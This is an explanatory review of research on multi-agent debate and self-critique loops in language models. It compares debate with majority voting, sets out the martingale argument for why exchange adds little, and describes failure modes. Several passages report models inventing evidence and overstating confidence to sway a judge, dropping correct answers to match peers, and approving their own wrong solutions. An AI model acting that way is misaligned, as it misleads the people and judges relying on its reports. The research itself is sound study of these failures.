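# How multi-round debate and critique between language models fail: repetition, premature consensus, noise and dependence on user effort

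## How multi-round debate and critique work, and four ways they fail

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. In a critique loop, a related method, one prompt produces a draft, a second produces a list of its faults, and a third produces a rewrite. Researchers proposed both methods in 2023 to improve answers from existing models without further training, expecting a second copy or a second look to catch what the first had missed. Later experiments often found that the extra rounds used more compute with little benefit, and some found that they turned right answers into wrong ones.

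### Agents, prompts, samples and rounds

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible next word fragment, or token, is. It writes by sampling from those probabilities one token at a time, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

An agent is one running copy of a model with its own prompt and answers. Three agents may be copies of one model with identical prompts, in which case their answers differ only because of random sampling. They may also be different models, or copies whose prompts assign them roles such as critic or judge. A round is one step in which every agent reads the previous messages and answers again. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) numbers the independent first answers round 0, so round 1 is the first in which agents have read each other's answers.

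*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes multi-round debate compactly. At round 0, agent *i* draws an answer based on the question alone. At each later round *t*, it draws a new answer based on the question and the answers that it and its neighbours gave at round *t* − 1. After the last round, a voting function returns the most common answer. With zero debate rounds, this procedure is a plain majority vote, so majority voting is a natural baseline for debate.

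Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems end debates by majority vote, a judge's decision, or consensus (no agent still objects). Nearly all also stop after a fixed number of rounds to avoid endless loops.

### Three procedures

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form of debate, in which the agents are equals. Each agent first solves the problem alone (round 1 in the paper). A program then pastes the other agents' full replies into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. The designer chooses how many times to repeat this step. In one example, the agents must count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed and answered 225. The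 other calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading both solutions, the first agent adopted the ruby count but miscalculated the emeralds and answered 560. After one more exchange, it answered 595.

Du and colleagues hoped for a "society of minds" that would maintain several lines of reasoning and test them against each other. With three agents and two rounds of debate, GPT-3.5 (the model behind the early ChatGPT) solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 69.0% for a majority vote. In some cases every agent started out wrong and the group still ended up right, which no vote over the first answers could have produced. The researchers also reported that debates usually ended in agreement, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the agents then affirmed with confidence. In long debates, the models mostly attended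 to the latest messages.

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) set up a debate with opposed roles and a judge. An affirmative debater speaks first. The negative debater's prompt states that it disagrees and must give its reasons and its own answer. After each round a judge, also a language model, decides whether the debate has produced the correct solution. The debate stops if it has, and otherwise continues for up to three rounds, after which the judge extracts an answer from the whole transcript.

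Debate was meant to counter what Liang and colleagues called "degeneration of thought", the tendency of a model reflecting alone to stay with its first confident answer. They tested it on 200 questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, the model has to work out how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The answer is four rather than three, because the trip around adds a turn. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% of the questions right alone, 29.5% with a vote over several samples, and 37.0% with debate. On a translation task, however, quality was highest after the first round when debates had to run for a set length, and adding a third and a fourth debater lowered the human ratings. As the text grew, debaters lost track of each other's views.

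The third procedure, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), needs only one model. The model writes a draft, responds to a prompt asking for specific faults and remedies, and then uses that critique to rewrite the draft. Earlier drafts and critiques stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid old mistakes. The loop ends when the critique contains a stop signal or after four passes. For example, if a program adds the numbers from 1 to *N* one by one, the model notes that it is slow, suggests the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, and uses the formula in the rewrite. The loop improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but it gained almost nothing on school mathematics.

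### One question followed through a debate

In an invented example, a shop raises a price by 20% and cuts it by 20% a week later. Three agents debate whether the final price is (A) the same as the original or (B) lower. The correct answer is B, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The agents answer as follows.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0, independent | A | A | B | A |
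| Round 1, after reading peers | A | A | A | A |
| Round 2, after reading peers | A | A | A | A |
| Reflection, round 2 | A | A | B | A |

Agent 3 changes its answer at round 1 (a flip), in this case from right to wrong. The majority vote is A, the wrong answer, in every round, so the debate doesn't change the group's answer, but it does remove the only dissent. A person who saw the two-to-one split at round 0 might check the answer with a calculator. By round 2 all three agents agree, so that person would have less reason to check.

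Debate can greatly increase wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all agents end with the same incorrect answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, ran five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from a hard multiple-choice test. After debate, the five were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers from the same model.

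The last row of the table shows the reflection control, in which each agent revises its own answer for as many rounds as in the debate but never sees its peers' messages. Agent 3 stays with B in this run, which suggests that the peers' messages caused it to switch to A in the debate. If it had also switched to A in the control, revision alone would have been enough to explain the change. One question isn't enough to establish the cause, so experimenters compare how often agents switch in each condition over hundreds of questions.

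The control can considerably change how a result is read. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, and 96.3% of the changed verdicts went towards the majority that the judge had just seen. Asking the judges to look again, without showing them their peers' answers, reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. Without this control, the rise would look like conformity, where a model changes its answer because its peers hold a different one and not because of a better reason.

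### Giving the alternative the same computation

The debate in the table used nine answers: three agents, each answering once alone and twice after reading. Comparing it with a vote over three answers is unfair, because nine independent answers cost no more. Suppose the model answers B on 60% of its runs. A vote over three runs is then right 65% of the time, and a vote over nine is right 73% of the time, without any exchange at all. (If the model answers B on only 40% of runs, more votes make things worse. Voting amplifies whichever answer already leads.)

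One flaw in the early evidence was that Du and colleagues compared debates with a vote over only three answers, fewer than the debates produced. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiment with the same prompts and model on all 1,319 test problems in a school mathematics set, instead of the original 100. Debate, which produced nine answers per problem, scored 83.0%, compared with 82.5% for a vote over three answers and 88.2% for a vote over nine.

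Counting answers still flatters debate somewhat, since agents in later rounds must also read their peers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of independent samples that use the same number of tokens as a debate:

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

*K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of times each one answers (including the first answer), and *r* is the answer's share of the combined length of prompt and answer. In the invented debate, *K* and *T* are both 3. If prompts and answers are equally long, *r* is one half and the debate takes as much compute as 15 independent answers. This assumes that agents read only the previous round; rereading the whole history takes more compute.

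Under the equal-computation rule, a test meant to show that exchange helps must give the alternative at least as much computation as the debate. A test meant to show that exchange doesn't help can give the alternative the same amount or less. Choi and colleagues did this when they found that voting roughly matches debate, since their vote only counted the debaters' first answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-read the tables of nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model and for which a vote over samples was also available. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with the vote instead. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion is a poor guide to the wider literature, and most of the 53 advantages were small enough to be noise. Still, beating a single answer is weak evidence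 that debate helps.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents receive the same question and no outside information, their messages contain nothing about the answer that was not already in the question. Debate can then help only by using more computation, so it has to be compared with other uses of that computation, such as more samples or one longer chain of reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat several multi-agent designs when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens.

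*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites equal-budget comparisons in which debate wins at some budgets and voting at others. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), debate beat voting at finding errors in model answers with the same token budget, using prompts that asked each debater to supply evidence the other had missed. When the output is an essay or a biography, there may be no most common answer to count. For such cases, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a different alternative to debate, in which one further model call reads all the independent drafts and writes the final version.

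### The four failures

**Redundancy** is exchange that uses computation but adds no new argument or correction. In the shop example, Agent 1 writes that a rise and a fall of the same percentage cancel out. Agent 2 replies that it agrees because the two percentages are equal and offset each other.

Chen and colleagues found that near-verbatim copying of this kind is the typical fault of debates that aim at consensus. Disagreement does not always prevent it. Qian had models debate 50 opinion questions, and strong agreement made up between 9.5% and 19.3% of replies when the models were told to be hostile, compared with at least 70.7% when they were told to be friendly. Yet over 90% of the final choices were the same as the initial ones, whichever models took part. Opinion questions have no right answer, so keeping the initial choice was not an error, but a reader of the transcripts could easily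 have overestimated how much the debate changed the models' choices.

**Premature consensus** is agreement reached before anyone has checked the answer against evidence or objections. Agent 3 notes that the second 20% applies to a larger amount, but says it will answer A because both colleagues find no change, and none of the three multiplies 1.2 by 0.8 to check.

Premature consensus does the most harm when the dissenter is the better informed agent. In the consensus-seeking debates of Chen and colleagues, pairs of unequal strength did no better than their stronger member, which gave up correct judgments to reach agreement. Redundancy and premature consensus often occur together, but repeating a correct answer only wastes some money, while settling early on a wrong one discards the objection that could have corrected it.

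In a **noisy debate**, irrelevant, mistaken or unstable messages make the final answer worse or prevent the agents from reaching one. For example, Agent 2 asks whether the price includes sales tax, and Agent 1 responds by calculating the tax. Two rounds later, the agents have used three different tax rates and still haven't chosen between A and B.

This example shows problem drift, a gradual move away from the task. The incentive to win can also create noise. In debates with assigned sides, Chen and colleagues found invented evidence and overconfident claims that misled the judge. In Shu's experiment, 277 of 600 items dropped out in the first round of debate because at least one judge's reply contained no readable verdict. Most of these replies came from one model, so the problem may lie more with a weak panel member than with debate itself. Before the debate, the judges had split four to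 three on 31.1% of the lost items, against 3.7% of those that remained, so the experiment lost a disproportionate share of the close cases, where a group decision would have been most useful.

**Over-reliance on user effort** means that the system works only if the user supplies missing facts, spots errors, restates requests or referees the exchange. For example, the system answers A until the user suggests trying a price of 100. It then computes 120, then 96, and changes its answer to B.

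Sometimes the final answer is right, but the user did the hard part. Research results can hide this when the experimenter takes the user's role. Huang and colleagues showed that some earlier self-correction loops had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Revising with the key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics from 75.9% to 84.3%, but two rounds without it lowered accuracy to 74.7%. Madaan and colleagues found the same limit on their mathematics task. ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" to its own solutions in 94% of cases, and the gain rose above five points only when wrong answers could be flagged by an outside source, which in ordinary use is often the user.

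Over-reliance on user effort is nearly the opposite of a user's over-reliance on the system, though the two are easy to confuse. A user who trusts the model too much reads a fluent explanation of A and reprints the price tags with too little checking, whereas the user in the example above has to do too much. The remedies also conflict, because a prompt that urges people to verify every answer may protect the trusting user but gives even more work to the one who is already repairing the conversation.

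### Why final accuracy is not enough

All four failures can produce the same score. On the shop question, the group would get zero whether it failed by copying, giving in to a peer, drifting into sales tax or waiting for a hint that never came. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about failed debates in general. The score shows that the system failed, but not whether the cause was the initial reasoning, the influence of peers, a missed chance to recover or the way the system combined the answers. A good score is little more informative, since Batra and colleagues note that an agent scores the same whether it adopts a correct answer because the argument persuaded it or because the peer sounded confident.

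Accuracy can also stay the same even when many agents change their answers. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right before a round, *c* the chance that the round corrects a wrong agent, and *m* the chance that it misleads a right one. In a simple model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, which treats *c* and *m* as constant however many peers are right, accuracy changes by (1 − *p*)*c* − *pm* per round. With *p* at 60%, *c* at 30% and *m* at 20%, the round corrects 12% of all agents and misleads another 12%, so accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy stays the same whenever *p* equals *c*/(*c* + *m*), so with these rates a group that starts above 60% gets worse with every round. A designer who saw only the flat score might conclude that the debate did nothing, and miss the chance to find and stop the messages that mislead agents.

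That requires a record of every agent's answer at every round, the messages, the cost and whatever the user contributed. For example, the experiments in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) included 100 difficult arithmetic problems on which a team of ten small models failed after debate but succeeded when each agent revised alone. The records show that at least one debating agent had the correct answer in the first recorded round on 96 of these problems, and a majority did on 56.

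## Five agents debating compared with the same five voting

A debate could raise accuracy because several agents answer the question or because they then discuss their answers. Choi and colleagues measured the two effects separately by counting the votes of five copies of a model before and after they debated. If the discussion helps, the second vote should be right more often than the first.

On average, the five agents were right less often when they debated than when they voted. The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The seven benchmarks covered random arithmetic (100 sums of the form *a* + *b* × *c* + *d* − *e* ÷ *f*), school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Debates lasted two, three or five rounds and used three layouts. In the fully connected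 layout, every agent reads every other agent's latest answer. In the ring layout, each agent reads only its neighbours' answers. In the centralised layout, one agent reads all the replies and writes the updated answer. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
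| Fully connected, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5 | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6 |
| Ring, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6 | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5 |
| Centralised, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7 | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7 |

The vote used five answers, while a fully connected debate of five rounds used thirty. Adding rounds lowered the average in the fully connected and ring layouts for both models. Centralised debates did worse than a single agent.

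### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Much of the vote's lead with Qwen comes from one benchmark, the arithmetic sums. The vote got 99% of them right, compared with 81.4% for a single agent and, for the fully connected debate, 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. Without this benchmark, Qwen's averages for the vote and two rounds of debate are essentially tied, at 73.2% and 73.4%. Five rounds still do worse, at 71.1%. With Llama, the vote stays ahead without arithmetic, at 69.7% against 67.2% for two rounds.

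The experiment shows that debate required three times as many answers as voting, without a reliable gain. It doesn't show that voting is much better than a short debate in general. Differences on single benchmarks are also noisy. The formal logic test has 126 questions, and Qwen's apparent gain there from two rounds of debate (55.6% against 54.0%) amounts to two questions.

The way a program extracts answers from the agents' replies can reverse the ranking of debate and voting. When Choi and colleagues scored school mathematics with the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' original debate study, Qwen agents got 75.3% by debating and 67.0% by voting. When they told every agent to end its reply with the answer in a fixed format, debate rose to 88.7% and voting to 94.0%. The older rules had marked correct answers as wrong because the program couldn't find them in the text. Some of the early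 evidence for debate may therefore reflect tidier formatting rather than more correct answers.

Larger models gave similar results. With three GPT-4 agents on four tasks, vote and debate never differed by more than about 1.5 points. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on school mathematics with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. When the small Qwen agents had different personas, debate scored slightly higher than the vote on medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%) but much lower on school mathematics (80.3% against 93.7%).

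Two comparisons from 2024, summarised in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), had already reached similar conclusions. Smit and colleagues, in *Should We Be Going MAD?*, found that debate did not reliably beat voting over samples and was more sensitive to its settings. Wang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, found that a single agent with a strong prompt came close to the best discussion method. Choi and colleagues then separated the effect of voting from that of exchange between agents, and gave a theorem to explain the result.

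### Why exchange might leave accuracy where it was

In the theorem's model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities. The chance that the agent gives an answer is that answer's number divided by the total. In each round, the agent looks at each agent's latest answer, including its own, and adds one to that answer's number.

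Suppose five identical agents start with belief (3, 2), where the first number belongs to the right answer. Each is right with probability 3/5, or 60%. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, which would move every agent's belief to (6, 4), still 60%. If four are right, the belief becomes (7, 3), or 70%. If only one is right, it becomes (4, 6), or 40%. The average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%.

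The same holds for any starting belief. Let *p* be the belief in the right answer, *S* the sum of the agent's numbers and *n* the number of answers it reads. The expected belief after the round is

(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. The proof assumes that an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads. This is true when identical agents all read each other, but may not be true when they read only their neighbors in a ring.

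If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. In the same example, if the agents first read each other's answers once and then vote on new ones, the majority is right 66.7% of the time, and after two rounds 66.2%. The average agent is no less accurate than before, but the same first answers have now influenced all five, so their errors cancel out less often.

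Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote becomes nearly certain to be right as the number of agents grows, provided the right answer is the most likely one. With belief (3, 2), this guarantee applies only above 50 agents, so the 68.3% comes from direct calculation.

The measurements only partly fit the martingale. Choi and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of individual agents by round, and most of the lines are close to flat. On common sense questions, Qwen's agents went from 82.3% to 83.4% over five rounds, but on formal logic they fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The arithmetic line appears to begin after the first exchange, so it looks flat but leaves out an earlier drop. Agents averaged 54.0% in the first recorded round, compared with 81.4% for an agent working alone. A martingale would not predict either drop. In a more direct test, Choi and colleagues reran single rounds of a formal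 logic debate five times each from the same starting point. For each round, the average result was within 2.3 points of the starting accuracy.

### If reasons carry information

Real agents usually see their peers' reasoning as well as the tally of answers. The model leaves out that reasoning, and its result depends on this simplification.

Suppose that correct answers in the example come with better reasoning, so each adds two to its number while a wrong answer adds one. The expected belief then rises from 60% to 68.3% in a single round. A vote taken after that round would be right 78.7% of the time, ten percentage points better than a vote with no debate. If the wrong answers came with the more persuasive arguments, debate would do harm. The theorem therefore shows that debate improves the average agent only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning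 via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues (2025), who model debate as inference about hidden concepts and prove that under some conditions it beats the majority vote.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models weigh reasons in this way, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researchers took debates in which the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, and changed only the messages that one agent read. Three short messages supporting the correct answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average, with nearly all of the gain in OLMo. The agent could still have been counting how many messages supported each answer, so the researchers also took the reasoning behind correct and wrong answers, deleted every mention of the answer itself, and matched the texts in length.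 Both models favoured the right answer more after reading correct reasoning than after reading wrong reasoning.

This is good evidence that models respond to the content of an argument and don't only count how many agents gave each answer. It is weaker evidence that debate moves them towards the truth. A model swayed equally by every argument would also end up closer to the right answer after reading correct reasoning than after reading wrong reasoning. Debate moves models towards the truth only if correct reasoning sways them more than wrong reasoning does, and we can't tell whether it does from the size of the gap between the two conditions.

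Zhao and colleagues compare corrections with losses in the group's answer instead of in single agents' answers. Debate gains over voting when it recovers a right answer that only a minority held, or finds one that nobody had at the start, and loses when it overturns a correct vote. Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions and a minority has the right answer on another 15%. If debate overturns 5% of the correct votes, it loses 3.5 percentage points. It must then recover almost a quarter of the minority answers to match the vote, unless it also finds some new ones.

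Their debates scored slightly higher than voting. With four agents, debate averaged 74.8% over eight test sets for Qwen3-4B, against 71.6% for a vote over 20 independent answers. For OLMo, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of Qwen's lead comes from one set of 60 questions about moral disputes, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, Qwen's averages are 78.3% and 77.5%.

With a fixed token budget, an agent that reads its peers' messages also has fewer tokens left for its own reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) proves, in a simple model of this trade-off, that voting does at least as well as debate unless the messages raise the highest accuracy an agent could reach, however long it thinks.

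### Repairs, and how close they come to the vote

If neutral exchange can't raise accuracy, a designer can try to bias which answers agents keep or adopt. Choi and colleagues tested three ways to do this with Qwen. In the oracle version, a program with the answer key locks an agent's answer as soon as it is correct. In the conformist version, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the follower version, an agent adopts the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time and otherwise generates a new answer.

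After five rounds in the fully connected layout, ordinary debate averaged 70.8% (in the run used for this comparison), conformists 75.2%, followers 75.8% and debate with the oracle 82.9%. The plain vote got 76.9%. Across all the layouts and round counts tested, the two realistic repairs, conformists and followers, averaged about 74% to 76%, always a little below the vote.

About two thirds of the followers' improvement comes from arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 67% back to 90%. Both realistic repairs work by keeping agents to the majority answer, which makes the debate more like the vote it is meant to outperform. A designer who has already computed the majority answer could return it directly.

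The oracle shows that preserving correct answers would be valuable, but its score overstates the benefit of debate. Agents get a new attempt in every round and keep any correct answer, so even guessing would raise their scores. On the task with only two options, where the ordinary vote scored 48.7%, the oracle version of the ring debate reached 66% after five rounds. The self-correction loops that Huang and colleagues criticised had the same flaw.

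Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried repairs that don't depend on the majority. They first reran the comparison with the same two models, five agents and five rounds. Voting again scored higher on most benchmarks, including school mathematics with Qwen (90.8% against 84.7%). Debate did slightly better with both models on formal logic and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They attribute this to harder questions producing more varied first answers, which gives the agents something to discuss. The correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debate was positive but tiny, at 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

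One of their fixes is to sample ten initial answers and start the debate from the five that differ most. This raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The other is to train agents to score their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and to use their peers' scores when revising. Zhu and colleagues prove that if confident answers are more often right, and agents weight answers by confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round.

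With both repairs, Qwen's debates scored 61.9% on formal logic, compared with 54.8% for the vote, and 36.1% on GPQA, compared with 33.5%. On the full set of general knowledge questions, the lead shrank to half a point (76.9% against 76.4%). These are the best results for repaired debate on these models, but the comparison isn't equal because the varied start requires ten answers before the debate begins, and the confidence method adds training that the original model used for the vote doesn't get. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) takes a related approach, training agents to criticise their peers' answers. It shows that criticism that favours the truth produces an upward drift in Choi and colleagues' model.

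### Whether extra rounds raise accuracy

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied the number of debate rounds. Three agents built on Llama 3 8B, each with an expert persona, discussed multi-step reasoning questions for between one and ten rounds and then voted. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, apart from a jump at the tenth. With the number of rounds fixed at three, accuracy tended to rise slightly with more agents, as one would expect if most of the benefit comes from having more answers.

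The same study compared rules for ending a discussion. Under a consensus rule, the agents talk until enough of them agree on one solution. Under a voting rule, they talk for three rounds and then choose among the proposals, so the vote follows a debate rather than replacing it. Consensus did better on three knowledge tests, by 2.8 points on average, and voting did better on three reasoning tests, by 13.2 points on average. Voting's lead on the reasoning tests varied widely, from 0.2 points on general reasoning questions to 13.1 on reading comprehension and 26.4 on long murder mysteries.

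Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting keeps several lines of reasoning open, while consensus catches small factual errors because several agents have to accept the same statement. Discussions lasted 3.4 rounds under voting and 1.4 under consensus, so the decision rule wasn't the only difference between them. When agents could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of those discussions ended without a decision. Scores rose by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted an answer before reading the others' answers.

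In studies from 2026, extra rounds added between zero and about two points. Batra and colleagues found that debate gained roughly one point over the first vote with Qwen and Gemma models and had no clear effect with Llama. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly on average, because its many wins and losses nearly cancelled out. Zhao and colleagues applied the same final judging step to the agents' answers at different stages, and it scored 76.5% on the first answers, 78.3% after two rounds and 78.5% after three. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of small models, recommends sampling and voting over debate at a fixed budget, and says two rounds are enough if debate is used anyway. It also found that pooling different small models and voting, without debate, lifted weak groups 10 to 20 points above their best member.

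Later rounds may also fail by losing the right answer, which is less visible than repeating old arguments. In one set of Zhao and colleagues' debates, at least one of four agents had the right answer on 84.0% of questions at the start but on only 76.3% after five rounds. Over the same period, the share of questions the majority got right rose from 72.3% to 76.3%. The two figures were then equal, so there was no correct minority left for a later step to recover.

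### A task where the first round of critique helped

Debate looks better when the agents can test their proposals. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written business problem into a mathematical optimisation problem. Two teams, one running on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-V3, each write the equations, turn them into code and run the code in a solver, a program that computes the best solution. If the two results match, the system returns the answer. If they differ or one fails, each team reads the other's equations, code and result, looks for mistakes in both teams' work, and revises, up to three times.

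In one problem, the teams had to find the cheapest mix of two brands of paint that met certain chemical requirements. DeepSeek-V3 allowed any amount of paint and got a cost of $68.06. GPT-4o allowed only whole cans, since paint is sold in cans, and got $78.00. After one exchange, each team switched to the other's approach, and after the second, they switched back. In the third round, both settled on whole cans and $78.00, which was correct. Both programs ran properly, so the solver's results revealed the disagreement but couldn't settle it, and the teams had to return to the problem's wording about cans.

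Fairly compared, debate added about two points on a benchmark of complex problems. The two teams scored 79.3% and 78.4% before any debate, and the full system scored 81.1%. The gain was three points on a set of industrial problems (74% against 71%) and seven on a set that the researchers had chosen for difficulty (70% against 63%). A plot of accuracy by round shows a much larger gain on the benchmark, from 54.1% with no debate to 79.3% after one round, but the starting figure is for plain GPT-4o, without the team's division of labour or its memory of solved problems.

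Both teams began with a wrong answer on 34% of the problems in that last set, and debate produced the right one in nearly a quarter of these cases. Voting can't recover any of them, and neither can a judge that only picks one of two finished solutions. The two judge models that Lin and colleagues tried scored 52% and 59%, lower than the better team alone.

Later rounds helped less consistently. They raised accuracy on the industrial problems from 71% to 74%, but on an easier benchmark accuracy fell from 93.4% after two rounds to 92.5% after three. The system avoids some of these losses by starting a debate only when the results disagree. Unlike the debates in Choi and colleagues' experiment, it uses two different models and a solver that supplies information not in the question, so its gains don't contradict their results.

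### Tests on newer models

Most of the models above are small, and stronger ones might judge an argument better. In *Debate, Not Voting*, Chauvin and Jager (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn 1,000 pictures of molecules into machine-readable formulas. Three specialist image-reading programs each proposed a structure. Four agents running on a Claude model then discussed the proposals. They could inspect the picture, check chemical properties with software, and redraw a candidate to compare it with the original. The discussion produced the right answer for 61.9% of molecules with Opus and 59.7% with Sonnet, compared with 52.7% for a vote among the three programs.

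The nine-point lead is large, but it doesn't show that debate beats voting in Choi and colleagues' sense, because the voters and the debaters were different systems. The debaters saw the image again and had tools that the voters lacked. A single Opus agent with the same image and tools might have done as well. The design also limits debate by barring agents from overturning a structure that all three programs agree on. During development, overturning such structures made results worse and never corrected a wrong answer.

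*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested models as judges of other parties' debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read a debate. Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not improve. These figures compare the same judge before and after reading, so they don't show whether taking several independent answers from GPT-5.2 would have raised accuracy as much. Qian used GPT-5.6 models in opinion debates but didn't measure accuracy.

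## Four models that return to arguments already made

*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) measured how close each new argument in a debate came to an earlier one. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship, each in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, for 426 debates in total.

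Unlike the debates in the last section, these have no right answer, and the agents take turns arguing for assigned sides. Each side has two speakers, who each take two of the eight turns. The first speaker opens and rebuts, and the second cross-examines and closes. Each speaker reads the debate so far before writing a turn of four or five sentences. On a given motion, each model kept the same role in all six languages, so differences between languages can't come from a change of speaker.

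### From speeches to a score

A fifth model, Llama 4 Scout, splits every turn into one to four arguments and writes down the claim each makes. Turns averaged 3.8 arguments. An embedding model then converts each claim into a vector, a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, and identical claims have a similarity of 1. For vectors of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

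Lai's measure, prior-argument similarity, takes each claim in a turn, finds the most similar claim from any earlier turn, and averages these highest values over the turn:

*s* = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* max*ⱼ* cos(*cᵢ*, *dⱼ*)

Here *c*₁ to *cₙ* are the claims in the current turn, and the *dⱼ* are the claims from all earlier turns, whichever side made them. The first turn gets no score.

In an invented debate on banning private cars from city centres, the first speaker claims that car-free streets bring shops more customers and that a ban would clean the air. The second speaker replies that car-free streets bring shops fewer customers and that night-shift workers have no bus home. The similarities might be as follows.

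| | Shops gain customers | The air gets cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Shops lose customers | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Night workers have no bus | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The highest values in the two rows are 0.86 and 0.38, so the second turn scores 0.62. The claim with the 0.86 value directly contradicts the first speaker. A teammate who merely repeated that shops gain customers might also have scored 0.86.

### Restatements, refinements and rebuttals

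Similarity rose as the debates went on, partly because the number of earlier claims that a new claim could resemble grew from about four in the second turn to about 27 in the eighth. If each earlier claim had a 10% chance of being a close match by accident, a new claim would match at least one of them 34% of the time in the second turn and 94% of the time in the eighth. Lai repeated the comparison between languages with a fixed number of earlier claims but published no such figures for the rise over turns, so it is unclear how much of the rise is real repetition.

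Some matches are plainly redundant. In one English debate, GPT-5.5 claimed that the quality of art can be assessed objectively, and two turns later its teammate DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed that it can be evaluated objectively (similarity 0.997). In an Arabic debate, the closing speakers for both sides argued that legal expertise and international trust are no reason to exclude the poor (similarity 0.953).

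Most close matches did more than repeat an earlier claim. Lai took 200 pairs from the most similar tenth of the English and Chinese claims and had a DeepSeek model sort them by how the later claim related to the earlier one. It labelled 35.0% as rebuttals, 36.5% as refinements and 28.5% as redundant restatements. An embedding mostly reflects the subject of a sentence, and a good rebuttal has the same subject as the claim it attacks, so a debate in which the speakers ignored each other would score lower on similarity than one in which they answered each other point by point.

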